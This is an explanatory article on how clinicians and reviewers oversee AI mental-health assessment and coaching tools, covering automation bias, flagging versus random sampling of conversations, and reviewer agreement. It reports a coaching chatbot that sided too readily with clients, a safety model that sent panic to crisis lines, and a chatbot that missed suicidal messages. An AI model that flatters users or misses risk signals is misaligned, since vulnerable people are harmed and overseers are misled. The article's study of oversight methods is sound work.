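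The evidence could not settle the matter. NICE had ten sources on Limbic Access and three on Wysa's tool. Most came from the companies or from authors with ties to them, and few compared people who used the tools with people who did not. The committee asked for studies that make this comparison and that check the problem descriptors clinicians assign against a recognised "gold standard" assessment. That check could show whether a tool misleads clinicians. Measuring how often clinicians agree with a tool is not enough, because high agreement might mean that the tool is accurate or that clinicians are copying it.

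Unaided interviews can also lead to errors. NICE's experts said that less experienced staff often collect too little information before assessments, and that this leads to wrong diagnoses. A tool that influences clinicians could still make them more accurate overall if it is right often enough.

NICE also asked for evidence on how much time the tools save after subtracting the time staff spend reading their reports, along with completion rates, staff and user opinions, and costs. In a published study, Limbic saved 12.7 minutes per assessment, and Wysa reports that its own tool saves 16 to 21 minutes. The clinical experts expected services to use that time for better conversations rather than shorter ones. One service instead gave most of Wysa's users half-length appointments, which leaves its clinicians less time to discover that a report is wrong.

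### When the advice is wrong

The experts are worried about a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a psychologist follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the psychologist fails to act because the software did not prompt them. Approving a mistaken diagnosis would be an error of commission, and failing to ask about suicide because the report showed low risk would be one of omission.

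The most relevant experiment is about choosing antidepressants. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, and gave each one 17 short descriptions of patients with depression. Five had no advice attached. The other 12 included a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model, but the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every drug for every patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

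Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Correct advice raised the average to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice lowered it to 0.299, which was statistically significant. If the clinicians had accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, they would have averaged 0.667, but they ignored much of the correct advice. Their average confidence stayed between 3.62 and 3.67 out of 5 in all three conditions, so a clinician misled by the software would probably not have felt less sure.

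The harm was modest, about 0.06 points, and the clinicians were choosing a drug for a fictional patient rather than assessing a real one. Their low score without advice also shows that ordinary practice was far from the specialists' preferences. Still, most of them worked in psychiatry, where this kind of decision comes up every week.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

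The studies' designs may partly explain the gap between their results. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish trust, before any wrong ones appeared. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so their clinicians had no chance to build trust in any one of them. A clinician who uses the same referral tool every day and usually finds it right is in a position more like the radiologists'. The effect of experience is also relevant, because many Talking Therapies interviewers are fairly new to the job.

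Other research suggests smaller effects in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks that meant little to them, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies where experts did something close to their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Similarly, wrong choices of questionnaire did not appear to sway clinicians in Limbic's usability test, though the company ran the test itself.

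A Talking Therapies clinician also has up to an hour with the user, which the radiologists and the g-AMIE reviewers did not have. Evidence from the user can outweigh a wrong suggestion, but will do so less reliably if the clinician has already chosen questions based on that suggestion.

### Keeping the clinician's judgement independent

Having clinicians record their own opinion before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that summarises research on automation bias. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, though. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong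 one. The 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but this figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a diagnostic case or only after answering it alone. The doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

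This result may not count against judging first, because the AI in the trial was very good. On its own it scored 87%, above either group of doctors, and deferring to a tool that accurate usually works well. The trial did not test what happens when the tool is confidently wrong. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when doctors pasted in their own answers, the AI's analysis seemed to drift towards them, even though it had been instructed to work independently. A service that wants two separate opinions therefore has to keep the clinician's view from the software as well.

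In a Talking Therapies interview, the clinician could make a judgment before seeing the model's and still keep the time saved by the referral chat. The clinician could read the questionnaire answers, the user's own words and any risk alert beforehand, while the record system hid the model's suggested diagnoses until the clinician had entered a provisional one. If the diagnoses differed, the clinician would have a reason to ask more questions or consult a senior colleague. Risk information should be visible from the start, because protecting the clinician's independent judgment doesn't justify withholding a warning.

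Requiring active confirmation is easier to arrange. In *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, an article presenting an AI assistant called Psypilot, Roca, Zangri and colleagues (2026) recommend that software label its output as a draft and require the clinician to confirm or edit anything of clinical consequence. They propose this as a design principle and do not test it. The g-AMIE trial included such a step, and the doctors edited many notes, but their edits seldom improved the diagnosis. Pressing a confirmation button can also become a habit, especially when errors are rare, so it doesn't show that the clinician has reviewed the assessment. It would probably be better to require the clinician to write the diagnosis and a reason from the interview, which takes longer but can't be done without thinking about the user.

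Another remedy is to link each claim in the report to the words that support it. Evidence on explanations in general is discouraging, though, and a plausible reason can make a bad suggestion more convincing. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong advice did the most harm when it came with a short list of the features of the patient's history it was based on, with the average score falling to 0.262. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI advice.

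A link to the user's own words lets the clinician check a claim rather than just read the argument for it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. If a report records that the user denied thoughts of self-harm, but the linked answer is "not really", the clinician knows at once what to ask about.

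Links of this kind wouldn't have revealed the missing ibuprofen, because the report had no sentence about it to link from. The software would also have to list the user's statements that the report left out and the standard questions the software never asked. The list of omitted statements would have shown the doctor that the user had mentioned ibuprofen before the message went out.

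## Checking a selection of conversations afterwards

In NHS Talking Therapies, a clinician meets every user, so someone looks at each assessment. Other services have no such interview, and a developer may want to know how its software behaves across all the services that use it. In both cases, someone has to decide how many conversations to read. Reading all of them is expensive and may not be the safest choice, because a reviewer who reads hundreds of conversations, nearly all of them sound, may stop noticing the few that aren't.

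Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, use this argument to defend selective review at Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists. The company employs three of the five authors, a fourth advises it, and the fifth works with it on research. They write that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes, citing a report on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran in the 1940s. As software improves, they argue, reviewers spend less time judging and more time waiting for mistakes, so requiring clinicians to check everything could make care less safe.

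### Watching a clock and reading a transcript

Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. After the first half hour, they noticed fewer of these jumps. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging the observers to concentrate had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the subject.

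Researchers still disagree about what declines over time. Observers may get worse at telling targets from other events, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking for a while. In an experiment by Thomson and colleagues, people had to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a series of words. For one group, the series also included near misses, the names of animals without four legs. Over time people responded less readily to both targets and near misses, but they did not get worse at telling them apart. Klein and Feltmate caution against concluding that this ability never declines. The distinction has some practical use, because a reviewer who has become too reluctant to report might improve if told to report every doubtful conversation, while one who has stopped taking in the words needs a break.

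A transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas a double jump in the clock test is over in a moment and an observer who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the images radiologists screen for cancer also stay on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so cancer screening is probably a better guide to transcript review than the clock test.

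Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 women, which took most of them over two hours. As they went on, they read faster and raised fewer false alarms, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a run and 3.24% by the 200th. However, a Norwegian study found a small drop in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases.

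The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, which may explain much of the difference from the laboratory results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their result holds for other kinds of work. Reading a transcript takes longer than reading a mammogram, which took a median of 36 seconds, and the reviewer may have to notice a question missing from the software's assessment. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that reviewers who control their own pace become unreliable after half an hour.

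Rarity is a separate problem from tiredness, and the evidence on rarity supports Scult and colleagues better. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but only about 1% of everything the radiologists read did. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in ordinary work.

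The frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two readings, because the radiologists knew the second was an experiment. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues that shows the same pattern. People searching displays missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People seem to stop searching sooner, and to need stronger evidence before reporting a target, when they expect to find nothing.

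Neither study used text, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues that did. Doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors, and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. So a service that has clinicians read everything should not assume they will find every error, even when they are rested.

If the problem is that bad conversations are rare, it should help to select conversations that are more likely to be bad. The reviewer would then read fewer sound ones, and may read each conversation more alertly because problems turn up more often.

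### How Grow Therapy chooses what to read

Clients use Grow Therapy's coaching tool between therapy sessions to reflect and practise skills, and they held 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, so it is not an assessment tool, but a service could choose assessment conversations for review in much the same way.

While one language model writes the coach's replies, a second checks each client message for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, partner violence and medical emergencies. If it finds a milder concern, the coach might ask whether the client feels safe at home, or suggest talking to their therapist. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line number and alerts the client's therapist, who then decides whether the client may use the coach again. Therapists can also read their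 own clients' conversations at any time.

Scult and colleagues do not report how soon therapists respond to these alerts. In an assessment service that copied the system, many users would not yet have a therapist, so their alerts would have to go to staff on duty.

Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. The company's clinical team wrote the scoring guide, and staff compare the model's scores with human ratings on a sample. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations. They prioritize those that set off a safety alert, read low-scoring and unusually long ones at a higher rate than the rest, and also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

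This reading led to at least two changes. Reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also noticed that the coach agreed too readily with clients about other people. If a client complained about a friend, for example, the coach would say the friend was in the wrong and not encourage the client to think about their own part in the quarrel. The team traced this partly to the coach's memory, because the model took on more of the client's view when it could see more of the earlier conversation. The company therefore reduced how much it could see. Scult and colleagues report that later checks confirmed both improvements, and that the new thresholds did not make the system worse at detecting real danger, but they give no figures.

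Both faults are hard to recognise in a single conversation, where sending a frightened person to a crisis line looks like reasonable caution and agreeing with an unhappy client looks like kindness. A clinician who read only their own clients' conversations might never have seen a pattern. An assessment tool could have similar faults, such as rating panic as suicidal risk or accepting too quickly that work causes all of a user's trouble.

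### What the flags leave unread

Reviewers rated conversations as poor about four times as often when the scoring model had flagged them as lower quality. Scult and colleagues conclude from this that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but that proportion also depends on how many conversations the model flags, a figure they do not publish.

Suppose the software flags 10% of 10,000 conversations, and 4% of the flagged ones and 1% of the others are poor. These rates are assumptions chosen to match the fourfold ratio.

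| | Poor | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

A team that read all 1,000 flagged conversations and recognised every poor one would find 40 of the 130 poor conversations, or about 31%. If it read 1,000 conversations at random instead, it would expect to find 13. Flagging roughly triples the number of poor conversations found in the same amount of reading, but more than two-thirds of the 130 would remain unread.

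If flagged conversations are always poor four times as often as the others, the share of poor conversations found depends only on how many the software flags. Flagging 5% of conversations would catch 17% of the poor ones, and flagging 20% would catch half. To catch 90%, the software would have to flag 69% of all conversations, so the service might as well read them all. The software could catch 90% while still flagging only 10% if its scoring improved so much that flagged conversations were poor 81 times as often as the others.

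The ratio may also make the software look better than it is. Scult and colleagues do not say whether reviewers could see the automated score as they read. If they could, automation bias would push their ratings towards it. But reviewers were less likely to find fault with a low-scoring conversation if the safety model had stepped in. Scult and colleagues explain that in many of these cases the intervention had already improved the conversation. A low score there probably reflected a difficult conversation more than a badly handled one. Reviewers might rate both a dull reply and an overlooked overdose as "poor", so the fourfold figure does not show how well the scores identify conversations where an overdose was missed.

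*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as judges of AI-written clinical notes and found them weak at spotting omissions. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make them usable for this, although others might. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment also missed many omissions, but about as often as they missed other errors. If language models have the same weakness with transcripts, a model that scores assessments would tend to give good marks to a polite, fluent interview in which the software never asked about suicide. A checklist of required questions would probably catch that more reliably than a general score for quality.

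A service can rely less on flags if people also read some of the unflagged conversations. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for American food benefits, where reviewers also have to find errors among many cases. When the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reached their accuracy target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews. The simulation assumed how well reviewers would perform, so it illustrates the logic but does not show that the approach works in practice.

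### What a random sample can find

In the example above, the reviewers would have to read some unflagged conversations to find out that 90 poor ones had been missed. Suppose they pick 500 of the 9,000 unflagged conversations at random and find five poor ones. Their best estimate is that 1% are poor, or 90 in all, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 210. The estimate is imprecise, but they can still conclude from it that the flags miss a great deal. If they had found 50 poor conversations in the sample, they would know that the scoring model was close to useless.

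Rare failures are much harder to find this way. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, a randomly chosen conversation has a 1 − *p* chance of not containing it. The chance that none of *n* such conversations contains it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Conversations read at random | Failure in 1 of 100 | Failure in 1 of 1,000 | Failure in 1 of 10,000 |
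|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 1,000. A failure that rare would still have affected about 350 of Grow Therapy's conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no missed suicide threats, they can be fairly confident that the software misses a threat in fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations, but they can't conclude that it never does.

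These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the failure when reading it. If reviewers overlook 30% of failures, as the radiologists did with cancers in their ordinary work, they need nearly 4,300 readings instead of 3,000. They are most likely to overlook failures in a random sample, because nearly everything in it is sound. A service could mix the random conversations with flagged ones and hide which are which, so that reviewers meet problems more often and can't pay less attention to the unflagged ones. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals routinely insert known cases to measure how many their staff miss. A service could do the same, for example with invented transcripts in which the software ignores a veiled mention of suicide.

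Sampling more narrowly makes a rare failure easier to find. If all the missed suicide risks occurred among the 5% of users who answered above zero on the ninth PHQ-9 question but whom the tool rated as low risk, a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 users overall would affect 1 in 50 of this group. Reading about 150 randomly chosen conversations from the group would then give a 95% chance of seeing one. Assessment tools suit this approach because they produce scores and labels that a service can compare. A service could also use the user's later diagnosis to find and read the conversations in which the tool and the interviewing clinician disagreed most. But users who hide their symptoms from the chatbot would be in none of these groups, so only a sample drawn from all the conversations could include them.

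Flags are therefore best for identifying users who may need help and conversations from which reviewers will learn the most per hour. Random samples are useful for estimating how much the flags miss and for finding fairly common faults that nobody thought to look for. A developer can test how a tool handles a rare emergency by staging it hundreds of times before launch, which is more sensible than relying on flags or random samples to reveal a fault. Grow Therapy does some of this with simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of their medication.

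### When staff read every message

Some research teams have read every chatbot reply. The best-known case is Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. In its randomised trial, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder had access to the chatbot, while 104 others were on a waiting list. Trained staff checked every reply after it was sent and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's commentary on the trial.

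Staff reviewed every conversation, but only afterwards, so a participant could read bad medical advice, and perhaps follow it, before anyone got in touch. The delay matters less if staff read quickly, and it is still far shorter than the wait for a monthly sample.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, Therabot. Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand messages. If staff had read a random tenth of the messages, they would have come across about three of the 28 problems on average. Reading flagged messages would have found more, particularly those expressing suicidal thoughts,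 because Therabot had a model that screened messages for signs of crisis. Flags might have been little help in finding the 13 bad replies, since the problem was in what the chatbot wrote.

The 28 interventions reflect only the problems that staff noticed. Nobody appears to have measured how many they missed, so the trial can't show whether people stay alert while reading thousands of mostly harmless messages. The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. A public assessment service could not choose its users this way, and would probably need to intervene more often.

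Despite the trial's good results, Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led its write-up, said in Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The Valley News (2026) reported that in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research studies.

Few other teams have supervised their chatbots so closely. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of 21 chatbots, most of them built for therapy or support. Most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. Among the exceptions, trained counsellors supervised the replies of VCounselor, a Chinese counselling chatbot, in real time, and clinicians monitored conversations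 with Limbic's therapy app, Limbic Care. Human moderators reviewed flagged content from two others, Clare and Emohaa. Clare's developers deliberately set its filter to flag too much, which takes more of reviewers' time but leaves less unread.

Studies that report no monitoring may still have had some, and commercial developers may use unpublished safeguards. Many of the chatbots were prototypes that people used once or for a few weeks. But the lack of reported monitoring is hard to dismiss, because one of the chatbots with the clearest failures, HopeBot, is an assessment tool that takes users through the PHQ-9 by voice. When researchers tested it with simulated suicidal messages, it failed to recognise them and offered general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

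Olisaeloka and colleagues call human review of conversations an ideal way to manage crises, but they doubt that anyone could read every message outside a trial. They suggest that software sort the conversations and pass the riskier ones to people, much as Grow Therapy does. This would improve a service where nobody currently reads conversations, but it also requires developers to decide what counts as a failure, and few seem to have done so. Only two of the 21 studies described a formal process for recording harmful events, and none defined a harmful event for this kind of chatbot. Without a definition, two reviewers could read the same sample and report different failure rates.

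## How far clinicians agree with one another

Two reviewers who agree on what counts as a failure may still not recognise the same failures. A service that says a clinician checked an assessment implies that another competent clinician would have reached much the same verdict. If that isn't true, the statement means little more than that one clinician had no objection.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different reviewers' ratings of the same material agree. For scores on a scale, researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC). *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than from error.

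Suppose two reviewers score two batches of five responses on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). One batch is of mixed quality, and the responses in the other are nearly alike. In both batches, reviewer B always gives one point less than reviewer A.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch, reviewer A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed batch, reviewer B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
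| Similar batch, reviewer A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Similar batch, reviewer B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

One common form of the ICC asks whether reviewers give the same score, and not just the same ranking:

ICC = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + variance between reviewers + leftover variance)

In the mixed batch, the variance between responses is 1.3. The reviewers' averages are 3.4 and 2.4, so the variance between reviewers is 0.5. There is no residual variance, because the reviewers differ by exactly one point on every response. The ICC is therefore 1.3 ÷ 1.8, or 0.72. In the similar batch, the reviewers also differ by one point on every response, but the variance between responses is only 0.2, so the ICC falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29.

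A low ICC can therefore mean that reviewers disagreed a lot, or that the answers they rated varied little in quality. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* gives an example from outside mental health. Nine experts rated 60 answers about sitting too much at work and reached an ICC of 0.93. The ICC was lower within each of the three sources of answers, where quality varied less.

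There is also no fixed pass mark. Koo and Li call anything below 0.5 poor, while other researchers draw that line at 0.4.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The most direct evidence on mental-health AI comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University. It tested general-purpose chatbots that reply to people in distress, not assessment tools. The study used invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, drinking and ADHD, which varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. For example, in one message the writer says plainly that they are drinking far more than before, while in another the writer mentions only that their after-work routine has become more "elaborate".

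GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists, with four to 13 years' experience, practised using the scoring guide together for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, producing 1,080 annotations in total.

| Factor | ICC for a single psychiatrist | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
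|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical help and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

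Every ICC is poor by either standard. Most of the harm scores were near the top of the scale, and this lack of spread is probably part of the reason the ICCs are low, as in the similar batch above. But it can't explain the differences between the psychiatrists' averages, which reached 1.69 points for boundaries.

Averaging several psychiatrists' ratings improves reliability, up to a point. With all the factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. If one reviewer has an ICC of *r*, the average of *k* similar reviewers has an ICC of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By this formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to get above 0.75, which is more than any service will pay to read a transcript.

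Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most over suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more disagreement over hallucinations. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by 0.602 points for responses about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point. The pattern is more striking among individual responses, as seven of the ten that divided the psychiatrists most were about suicide or self-harm.

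### Three outlooks, or three people

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different idea of a good response. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly forgiving if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about keeping the person engaged, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context. A reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and the software has no information about how isolated the user is or whom they could turn to.

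Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that an average of the three scores represents nobody's clinical judgement. That would be a fair objection to averaging "call tonight" with "no action needed". But the evidence for three coherent outlooks is weaker than the evidence for disagreement. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so a clinical philosophy can't be separated from a personal habit of scoring. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. People asked to explain their scores afterwards may also make their reasoning sound tidier than it was.

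The harm scores also fit the account badly. On the printed scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so the more natural reading is that C saw the least danger and B the most. C would then have been strict about disclaimers and warmth but lenient about harm, and the psychiatrist who put safety first would not be the one who found the most danger. Jafari and colleagues instead take C's high scores to mean that C found the responses more harmful. That is hard to believe, because C would then have rated nearly every reply from four mainstream chatbots as close to lethal.

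The dispute over boundaries may be partly about wording. C scored 332 of the 360 responses 2, and said a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't pretend to offer therapy. The scoring guide describes a 4 as including both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where one is needed. A seems to have given credit for the referral, while C marked responses down for the missing statement.

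Much of this disagreement would probably have disappeared if the psychiatrists had answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the response disclosed that it came from an AI, and whether it recommended professional help. They could still disagree about whether a chatbot *should* have to disclose that it is an AI, but a service can settle that with a policy instead of leaving it to each reviewer.

These three also lacked the context a treating clinician has when checking an assessment. They saw one reply at a time, without a patient or a history. As B pointed out, each had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and they may have imagined different people. The study is better evidence about quality reviewers, who work from text alone, than about treating clinicians, though even quality reviewers usually have a whole conversation to read.

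### Agreement with the patient in the room

Meeting the patient does not make clinicians agree, either. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, it ran field trials at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports how often they agreed, using kappa, a measure for yes-or-no judgements:

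kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means clinicians agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Among adults, kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia. It was only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, both of which NHS Talking Therapies treats.

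In a clinic where 30% of patients receive a diagnosis of major depression, a kappa of 0.28 means that a second clinician will diagnose it in about 50% of the patients the first clinician diagnosed with it, and in about 22% of the others. One clinician's diagnosis is therefore informative, but it is an unreliable standard for measuring an AI tool's accuracy.

Some of this disagreement was about labels. Many patients had several problems at once, and one clinician might list depression, anxiety, alcohol use and post-traumatic stress where another thought that post-traumatic stress explained everything. Patients may also have described themselves differently on the two occasions, which can't happen when two reviewers read the same transcript. But agreement also varied between centres using the same criteria. For major depression, kappa was 0.42 at one centre and 0.13 at another.

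Clinicians in the trials also rated how worried they were about suicide. Their agreement was mediocre for adults and indistinguishable from chance for children. Patients' answers to a symptom questionnaire were mostly more consistent from one visit to the next. This favours tools that collect such answers well, although a person can consistently deny something true.

Agreement can be much higher when the task is narrow. *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews* reports an ICC of about 0.99 between two raters using a standard depression scale. The raters scored the same recordings, and the patients ranged from almost no symptoms to many, both of which raise an ICC.

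Fixed questions help less when the interview is repeated. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers put standardised questions to 60 people twice, about nine days apart on average. Agreement between the two interviews (kappa) was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder. Two careful interviewers could easily reach different conclusions about a man who dreads meetings because he feels watched.

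The Romanian hospital notes are an intermediate case. Before Presacan and colleagues tested any models, two psychiatrists read all 1,048 notes and decided whether each contained enough information for a diagnosis. They agreed on 90.4%, but both called 81% of the notes sufficient, and when one answer is so common, two people will often agree by chance. Kappa was a moderate 0.593, while a statistic designed to cope better with lopsided answers gave 0.874.

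The raw percentages are more useful here than either statistic. Both psychiatrists judged about 9% of the notes insufficient to support a diagnosis, and they disagreed about another 10%. So when at least one of them judged a note insufficient, the other agreed slightly less than half the time. They agreed reliably about the easy cases, but a service wants a second opinion mainly for the harder ones.

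When both clinicians thought there was enough information, they gave the same exact diagnostic code 79.9% of the time and chose the same broad family of disorders 89.5% of the time. A reviewer can judge whether someone has a mood disorder more dependably than which mood disorder it is, and the broad family may be all a service needs to know to decide where to refer them.

### Using two opinions

The obvious remedy is a second reader, at least for users who may be in danger. The effect depends on how the service combines the two verdicts. A service that asked for more information whenever either Romanian psychiatrist wanted it would have sent back about 19% of the notes, compared with only 9% if both had to want it.

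For suicide risk, it makes sense to act if either reader is worried. Suppose each reader misses 30% of serious problems and wrongly flags 10% of sound conversations. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 9% of the serious problems but wrongly flag 19% of the sound conversations. The unnecessary phone calls are justified when a missed problem may lead to a death, but not for every mild case of anxiety, because they would take time from other users.

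Two reviewers of the same transcript will share some mistakes, so the second should at least not see the first one's verdict. It may also help to pair reviewers with different outlooks, such as a psychiatrist and a nurse from the local community. Reviewers with the same outlook will agree more often, but partly because they overlook the same things.

When clinicians disagree more, a service needs a way to settle their disagreements. Presacan and colleagues sent disputed notes to a senior psychiatrist, who chose a label without knowing who had given which one. This gave them one final label per note, which they needed to test software. They did not test whether the senior psychiatrist's labels were more accurate or whether the procedure would lead to better care.

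Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of resolving disagreements through discussion. They argue that there may be no correct answer to find, and that pressing experts to agree can produce a false consensus. This is a serious concern when training a model, but a service has to decide how to respond to a particular user, and it can do so without ruling that one clinical philosophy is right. If two reviewers disagree about whether a user is suicidal, someone should contact the user before the disagreement is resolved.

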